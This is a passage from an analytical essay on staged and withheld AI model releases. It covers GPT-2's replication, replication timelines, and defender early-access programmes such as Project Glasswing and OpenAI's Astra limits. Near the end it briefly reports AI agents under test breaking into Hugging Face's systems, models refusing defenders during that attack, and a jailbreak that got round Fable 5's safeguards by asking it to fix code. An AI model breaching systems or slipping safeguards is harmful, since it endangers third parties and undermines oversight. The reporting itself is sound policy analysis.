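The nine months produced evidence on questions that had been mostly speculation in February. Most of the evidence about dangers came from sharing the full model privately with partners, who could study before its public release how convincing it was and how extremists might use it. The public stages mainly showed what ordinary users would do with the model. They used it to complete computer code, correct grammar and build systems that answer medical questions, and a developer named Adam King put it on a website where anyone could try it without programming. A developer short of time could therefore learn much about the dangers through partners alone, but would learn less about everyday use.

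It is much harder to show that the procedure prevented any harm. From August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's, and by November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse such a model, or perhaps some did so unnoticed, with a tool nearly as good as the full model. Either way, withholding the full model for those last months probably made little difference. The evidence is weaker for February to August, when the public versions were less convincing and the full model might have attracted misuse that they did not.

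Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. He quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone may foresee an event correctly but is unlikely to get its timing right. OpenAI was right that language models would make fake text cheap to produce, but it expected serious trouble from a model that was still too weak. An inventor with a short lead should avoid spending months on the staged release of a harmless model. In the discussion of *GPT2, Five Years On*, one contributor recommends having more people, including some in government, track what AI systems can do, which would help developers judge when a staged release is worth the time.

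### What later developers kept

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 in order of size, but later developers seldom did this with their models. DeepSeek, for example, released six smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Developers now more often widen access to a model in steps.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, described the options in 2023. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges them on a scale of six levels:

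- Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's Gopher.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over a set period, as with GPT-2.
- Hosted: people use the model through a website or an app on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Cloud or API: people can connect their own software to the model, but the developer still runs it, as with GPT-3.
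- Downloadable: people can get the weights but not everything else, such as the training data.
- Fully open: the developer publishes every part, as the BigScience research group did with its language model BLOOM.

More open release lets outsiders study a system more thoroughly but gives the developer less control. Staged release differs from the other levels of release because it describes how access changes over time. Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 from the day OpenAI released it, so OpenAI could not reverse any stage. A developer that starts with hosted access can still withdraw it, as Meta did in 2022 when it took down the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days.

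A developer that starts with hosted access and plans to publish the weights later risks having them leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, before the company was ready to release them. Solaiman therefore advises developers to put safety measures in place early and guard against leaks.

Solaiman also found that language models became less open after GPT-2, especially the most powerful ones from large companies. Safety was only one possible reason, since a company that keeps its weights private can also charge for access. Model cards also became more common, and both Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 had one.

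The term has become looser as a result. According to *Staged release*, a reference post on the subject, it now usually means that a laboratory gives narrow access to a closed model, fixes the problems it finds and then widens access. The laboratory can start with fewer users, a weaker version or fewer functions, for example by not allowing fine-tuning. *Staged release* argues that this probably matters little for models only slightly better than their predecessors, or for a laboratory that already tests and monitors its models very well. It will probably matter more, according to the post, once small improvements can enable catastrophic misuse.

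*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, uses as its case study Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a much larger jump in capability than GPT-2 was. It finds that a release's effect on welfare depends on the gap in capability between defenders and attackers rather than on the models' overall capability. On this view, a developer should choose its first users for what they can protect, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. OpenAI instead chose its GPT-2 partners for the research they could do.

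Some people who want the weights to become public eventually still support staged release. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes publishing the research papers first, then offering access through an API or a website, and releasing the weights last, when developers understand the system's safety better. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that developers should consider how easily people can use a system, since a convenient interface brings in more users of every kind, including malicious ones. King's website gave GPT-2 a convenient interface, and so more users, without changing the model.

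All these plans leave the timetable to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead proposes that regulators administer the levels of access. Developers would then be less free to skip a stage when a rival comes close, but the regulators would need to finish their work before the lead ran out.

OpenAI left roughly three months between one version of GPT-2 and the next. Solaiman says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights only eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* That is enough time to find obvious faults, but not to repeat studies like those at Cornell and Middlebury. A large laboratory with three usable months could fit in one interval as long as OpenAI's, or several shorter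 ones if it had already recruited its partners and prepared their tests.

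## How fast withheld models were replicated

Staged release works only while other developers can't build the withheld model themselves. For well-known models since 2019, they have needed between four months and almost two years to do so. The table shows the first follower that came close to each original, with the months counted from the original's announcement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, appears twice because one follower surpassed it privately long before another gave outsiders the weights of a comparable model. Most GPT-3 figures come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier carried out for Rethink Priorities in 2022. Most other cost and quality figures come from the followers themselves.

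| Model and date announced | What the developer withheld | First comparable follower | Months | Stated cost | Quality against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Three larger versions, training data and training code | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | About $50,000 of cloud computing | Similar on most tests |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights | Gopher, December 2020, unpublished for a year | 7 | None stated | Better |
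| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights | OPT-175B, May 2022, weights on request | 23 | About $6 million of computing, by Cottier's estimate | About 2% less accurate on average |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Code and weights | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 | None stated | About level on one standard test |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Weights, method and full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | About $0.3 million, on top of a base model that cost about $5.6 million | Level with the full o1 in mathematics, weaker on science questions |
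| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Weights, at first | None needed: somebody leaked the weights | 0.4 (12 days) | None | Identical |

Stable Diffusion is there for contrast, as a leak and not a replication.

### Two student replicas of GPT-2

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He had never worked with transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or with the specialised Google chips he trained on. A Google programme for researchers gave him free use of a machine that he thought was more powerful than OpenAI's, and the training took about a week. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting data and on trial runs. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave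 him a convincing reason not to.

The replica was far weaker than GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely ones. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives the replica's perplexity on three standard tests, which he ran with OpenAI's help. It scored 43.8 on WikiText-2, where GPT-2 scored 18.7. On Penn Treebank it scored 202.3 against 36.5, and on LAMBADA 109.5 against 8.6. According to OpenAI, the best results before GPT-2 were 39.1, 46.5 and 99, so the replica was also worse than the best earlier models. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download.

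Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI, so the problem was in how he trained the model. OpenAI's paper did not give all the training settings, and he had to guess some of them. He used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had. He also collected his own data and devised his own way of feeding it to the model. He missed the problem in his first evaluation because he had let test material mix with the training data. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, but he did not fix them.

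*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, attributes Leahy's decision not to publish the replica to discussions with other researchers. An hour with OpenAI's staff did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, persuaded him in a later conversation by arguing that somebody will one day build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raises a safety concern. Leahy knew by this time that his model was weak, so he gave up little by withholding it, though he thought somebody could still save computing power by using it as a starting point. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to rebuild GPT-3 in the open, and then Conjecture, the company with the strict secrecy rules described earlier.

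Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built the replica that did come out, with two colleagues. They had no experience in language modelling either, but they had better material to copy. They took the code for the fake-news model Grover, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept nearly all of its settings. Grover's developers had withheld their own largest models, but the code they shared helped the group rebuild OpenAI's.

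In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues followed the outline in OpenAI's paper to assemble their training data. They gathered web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia, because several tests draw on it, and then pages that were not in English, near-duplicates and very short texts. They turned words into numbers with the encoder that OpenAI had published with the small GPT-2, so the first stage of the staged release supplied a part for the replica. They tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about missing details, without success.

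They valued the computing at about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google provided it through the same programme that had helped Leahy. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets", so the match was not complete. They published because of Cohen's argument about countermeasures and because, they said, many others could also replicate the model. They released the replica in August, shortly after OpenAI published its half-size version.

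The students' dataset, OpenWebText, has stayed in use longer than their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan thinks it became a standard because OpenAI never released its own data. Facebook also trained RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText. OpenAI adapted RoBERTa in 2019 to detect GPT-2's output, so its main countermeasure relied partly on data that outsiders had collected because OpenAI withheld its own.

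### GPT-3 and the price of a training run

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3's structure and training settings in a paper but withheld the weights, and customers could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how this model and eight similar ones spread, and consulted about 30 experts. Many of his figures are rough estimates, some with ranges that span a factor of ten, and he warns that they come from a few cases in one narrow field.

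Google's sister company DeepMind was first to catch up. It had Gopher, a larger and better model, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. But it published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not have known that OpenAI's lead was over. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that it delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. OpenAI therefore probably had GPT-3 at least 11 months before DeepMind had Gopher.

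Everybody else waited much longer for the weights. Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. It was about 2% less accurate on average on the 14 tests used for both models. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and Cottier thought that hundreds or thousands of people could get them this way. Two months later the BigScience group released BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. Even so, in November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for immediate download, which left people without money or a research post still waiting after two and a half years.

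EleutherAI tried to shorten this wait but could not. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Both were useful to researchers who wanted to study the internals of a model, but neither was a replica of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group computing time for the second model, but not enough to train one the size of GPT-3.

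Cost explains most of the difference in how fast GPT-2 and GPT-3 were replicated. Replicating GPT-2 took $50,000 worth of computing, which a student could get from a generous sponsor. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that the total was about $49 million including trials and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta needed about $6 million in total and a core team of 11 instead of 25, mainly because it had newer chips and could use software and methods that others had published in the meantime. Cottier was 85% confident that, up to May 2022, only technology companies with more than $10 million had built a publicly known model of this class, either alone or with universities or governments.

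### AlphaFold 3 and o1

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them. The company described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not publish the code. Scientists could use the model on a website, with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Many protested, because a published method normally comes with the means to check it. Four months after the paper, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The start-up reported a success rate of 77% on a common test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November Google DeepMind published its code and offered the weights to academics. A few days later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely.

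These followers had an easy start because the *Nature* paper came with a detailed step-by-step description of the method, and the most important training data, known protein structures, had been in a public archive for decades. They still had to do a lot of engineering because the code was withheld, but they had little left to discover.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek nevertheless previewed its own reasoning model in November and published R1, with its weights, in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the finished o1, and 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7%.

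DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000. That figure is low because it excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had already done most of the expensive work when it turned to reasoning, so the four months show how long a well-prepared follower needed for the last step. A group starting from nothing would have taken much longer.

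Replication in this strict sense is rarer among the models of 2026. Developers now mostly release the next version of their own system and compare it with the closed ones, and nobody announces when a particular model has been rebuilt. The nearest equivalent is the lag of four to seven months that AISI reported on cyber tasks, which falls within the range of the older cases. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the most important withheld model of the year, but its history fits better under early access for defenders.

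### What set the speed

The largest laboratories mainly needed to see that a model like GPT-3 worked. Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and computers to build one before May 2020, but according to Cottier they hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. He guesses that OpenAI's publication brought their work forward by six months, and is 90% confident that the true figure is between one and 18 months.

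This gives a rough real-world value for *f*, the fraction by which news of an invention cuts the followers' remaining time. DeepMind took seven months after the announcement. If it would otherwise have needed 13, the news cut its time by 6/13, or 46%. Cottier's range of one to 18 months saved gives values from 13% to 72%. The central value lies between the two assumed earlier, a quarter for a large laboratory with a known method and four fifths for a small group with a new idea. That seems about right, since scaling up a language model was a known method that few people believed in. But DeepMind was probably already working on forerunners of Gopher, which would put the true value nearer the lower end of the range.

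For less wealthy followers, access to computing power mattered most. Cottier estimates that in the average GPT-3 project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Sponsors could remove this obstacle, as Google did for the GPT-2 replicas, but only for models whose computing they were willing to fund. Training also gets cheaper over time. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, calculated that training GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000 and that he could now train a better model for about $73. The cost had therefore fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At this rate, a six-month delay makes a replica more than a third cheaper, which hardly matters to a large company but may make the replica affordable for a smaller one.

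Skilled people can partly replace money. Cottier thinks a developer with only about $2 million for computing would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, he thinks, it could have afforded more failed runs, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Leahy had the hardware for a good replica of GPT-2, but his model turned out badly because he didn't yet know which of his choices would ruin it.

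Withholding details of a recipe therefore delays some groups more than others. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by two months and Meta's OPT-175B by two weeks. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publishing code mainly helps less capable groups. The settings published in the GPT-3 paper saved EleutherAI about another month. The lack of a ready dataset was a smaller problem, delaying the group by about four weeks. These are all short times compared with the 23 months it took to replicate GPT-3, and withholding one item seldom gains more than a few weeks if the rest are public.

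But each piece that becomes available makes the next easier to replace. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which smaller models, datasets and software spread first, and the model that developers wanted to contain follows. OpenGPT-2, built with a borrowed encoder and program, is a small example.

Access to the original model's outputs has so far helped less in these cases than one might expect. Customers could query GPT-3 from 2020, and Solaiman notes that EleutherAI used this access to work out the sizes of the versions on offer. The access did not help EleutherAI pay for a training run. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, and o1's users never saw its full reasoning, so how much such outputs contributed to R1 is still disputed.

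### What the dates leave out

Every date in the table depends on how good a copy must be to count as a replica. If Leahy's announcement counted, the replication time for GPT-2 would be under four months, but once he had measured his model properly, it did not qualify. OPT-175B only just meets Cottier's standard, which allows a replica to differ from the original by no more than 2% on the same tests. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 1%, GPT-3 would have had no successful replica by the end of his study. Followers also report most of the scores themselves and have an incentive to choose tests on which they do well. The table may therefore show replications as faster than they were.

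Private replicas can make replication look slower than it was. Some of the groups that OpenAI knew had rebuilt GPT-2 may have finished months before OpenGPT-2. In August 2019 the chip company Nvidia trained a model of GPT-2's type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. We know that DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year only because it eventually disclosed the date. A company that matches a rival's capability without announcing it leaves no public record, but an inventor with a short lead most needs to know about such companies.

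Strong followers also have little interest in making an exact copy. Cottier found only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, Meta's and EleutherAI's. Nine other models of the same class appeared before Meta's. Their developers preferred a larger model, another language or a better training method, because novelty brings more attention than repetition. DeepMind ended GPT-3's lead in seven months, but counting only replicas would put the lead at nearly two years.

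Models that nobody tried to rebuild are harder to account for. All the originals in the table were famous, and publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the models that followed it. A model that its developer never mentions attracts no imitators, so it would not appear in the table. Some company may have kept an important method to itself for years this way. The recorded cases are therefore mostly ones in which the inventor had already given away the most valuable part of the secret, and an inventor who stays silent might do better than any of them.

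### How many months withholding gained

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, so the public waited six months for a similar model and nearly nine for the original. The delay was shorter for other laboratories, but nobody can say how much shorter without knowing when the private replicas were ready. By November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that withholding the model could no longer stop motivated people, because they could reproduce the results anyway.

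Withholding GPT-3's weights delayed DeepMind by at most seven months, researchers with a good application for access by about 23 months, and the general public by at least 26 months, if BLOOM counts as a good enough replication. This is the longest delay on record, and it was due to the cost of training. OpenAI's four months of silence before the announcement probably slowed the other leading laboratories as well. Cottier thinks this effect was significant but did not try to quantify it.

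Academics who wanted to run a model like AlphaFold 3 on their own computers waited four months, and companies that wanted to do the same without restrictions waited about six. Google DeepMind's own release would have ended the academics' wait at six months anyway, so the replications shortened it by only two months.

OpenAI's secrecy about o1's method delayed DeepSeek by at most four months. Even with the full method, DeepSeek would have needed some weeks to train and test R1, and it may have begun similar experiments before September 2024. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when it started, so OpenAI's secrecy could account for most of the four months or almost none.

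## Giving defenders access first

Withholding a model only postpones its misuse, but some kinds of misuse depend on weaknesses that people can repair in the meantime. Software flaws are the clearest case. A model that finds them can help both attackers and the people who maintain the software. If the maintainers get the model first, fewer flaws will remain by the time others have a similar model.

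In April 2026 Anthropic gave such organisations early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. It named the programme Project Glasswing.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed a fix. Someone first has to verify the flaw, because models also report flaws that don't exist. The finder then discloses it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, and the patch can even help them for a while, because it shows them where the flaw is.

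The slowest step in this chain limits how many flaws get fixed. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a week, reviewers verify 100 of them and maintainers patch 20. A faster model would not increase the number patched, and more reviewers would only lengthen the maintainers' backlog. In a head start of 26 weeks, the maintainers would patch 520 flaws. If users took 13 weeks to install each patch, only the 260 patches from the first 13 weeks would be installed by the time attackers got a similar model.

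### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public.

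Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

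It gave more detail about open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws.

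Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. Many maintainers also had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

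In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### Counting the fixes

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, gives a much harsher account of the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reported on 9 November that Anthropic had marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed, or about one in 175.

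Both numbers come from Anthropic, but the smaller one is from its disclosure ledger, a public list of individual findings. On its summary page, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches on 2 November. The table compares that page with figures for May from Anthropic's progress report and from the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

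| Open-source flaws, all severities | By 22 May | By 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The ledger has listed fewer fixes than the summary page since the start. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the summary page. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Part of the gap probably comes from the disclosure rules. Anthropic names the project and the flaw only when the disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch. It also updates the ledger in occasional batches.

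The choice of count changes the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck concluded that fixes had stalled because the ledger gained only 15 between September and November, but Anthropic's summary count rose by 208 over the same period. Outsiders cannot check the patches missing from the ledger, but VulnCheck's research suggests that the ledger undercounts fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records (the standard public identifiers for software flaws) to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. This is only rough support for the higher figure, because a CVE record does not prove that a patch exists.

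Even the count of 629 fixes may be too low, because it misses some unannounced patches and leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. Dividing it by the 37,966 candidate flaws is also misleading, because people have checked only about a sixth of them. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

That is still a poor result after seven months. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check and some of those will be wrong.

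Verification is slow too. In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It responded with OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan of their project. Maintainers get the findings sooner, but they have to verify them as well as write the patches. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by November, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

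Nobody has measured how many users have installed the patches. The security company Tuskira estimates that a large company has a working fix installed three to five months after a flaw is privately disclosed. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* explains the delay. Scanning tools need time to pick up the announcement, and companies often spend two to six weeks testing a patch in case it breaks something. One flaw in a shared component can also require updates to many other programs.

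### Owners who fix their own code

Organisations have fixed flaws much faster in software they own. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

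The other fast case used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had begun selling Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers were patching one or two a day from Anthropic's reports. The difference is very large, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

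Anthropic attributes this mainly to who owns the code. A company that scans its own code can skip private disclosure, and it pays developers to write patches. If it also runs the software on its own servers, it can install the fix the same day. An open-source volunteer may have none of these advantages.

Owners can also work through one program thoroughly. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so fixing two of a program's twenty flaws provides little protection. In September the fixes in Anthropic's ledger averaged fewer than two per project. Mozilla's 271 fixes were all in one browser, which probably made the browser considerably harder to attack.

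It is also unclear how much the 2,100 patches depended on the secret model. Many organisations had many flaws that a public model could find, but lacked the time or motivation to look. Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many of them to start. The announcement may therefore have helped as much as the early access, at least for companies with their own developers.

Anthropic has since tried to let more code owners benefit from its stronger models. From August, Claude Security ran its scans on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reported that customers could scan code they owned and see the findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the grants are meant to pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work and designing software that rules out whole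 classes of attack. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but the scarcest resource in open source has been the time of people who can review patches.

### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. AISI tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten.

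Ten attempts are too few to separate these two results. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The new version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. So Anthropic may still have been ahead, but not by much. The test networks had no active defences, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that the results do not show how the models would perform against defended networks.

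On 2 June Anthropic gave a different forecast. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. GPT-5.5 does not contradict this, since it was one model from one company. OpenAI had also strictly limited the public version and gave a less restricted one only to vetted defenders.

Defenders mostly need to know when attackers will be able to use such a model freely. Attackers could gain that access through a release without safeguards, a way around the safeguards, stolen weights or a comparable open-weight model. Open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, the head start would end between August and November 2026, though open-weight developers may take longer to match such a large jump.

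This leaves very little time once installation is included. By Tuskira's figure, it takes three to five months to get from disclosure to installation, so with a seven-month head start, only flaws disclosed in the first two to four months would be closed in time. With a four-month head start, only those disclosed in the first month would be, at best. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, which helped them but not the open-source maintainers who had not yet heard from Anthropic.

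### Fable 5 and the government's order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. Its safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. Selected Glasswing partners got the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

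A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Evidently it either changed its judgment quickly or had already been close to finishing the safeguards. Anthropic said its staff, the British and American governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

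On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

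In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order. It objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts. It argued that the standard applied in this case would stop nearly every new model from any leading developer.

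According to Anthropic, the trick was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make the same request every day, so safeguards against it are hard to design. The order also cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for two and a half weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. An inventor who plans around a few months of early access therefore has to allow for the possibility that a government will cut off defenders too.

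### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI separated access to a model from access to its most dangerous abilities. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations two days later, and paying subscribers and developers were to follow within days.

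The public version refuses advanced cyber work. OpenAI initially allowed such work only for a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, which offers general models with fewer restrictions (Daybreak Blue) and models trained specifically for security research (Daybreak Red). *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company checks applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and requires legal assurances.

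A defender admitted to the lower level of access could still get almost no help with advanced security work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model it was built on, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its public safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access.

Restrictions can let prohibited requests through and can also block defenders. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, so about one in twelve got through. A model may also refuse to help defenders in an emergency if they aren't on the approved list. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models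 against the attack, but the models refused and the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

TNW's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes two camps, one that favours access by invitation and one that favours access for anyone who passes a check. An invited group is easier to watch, but it leaves out most organisations that need protection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have since grown more alike. On 6 October Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into one level of a three-level programme that security teams can apply to join.

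### The critics and Anthropic's answers

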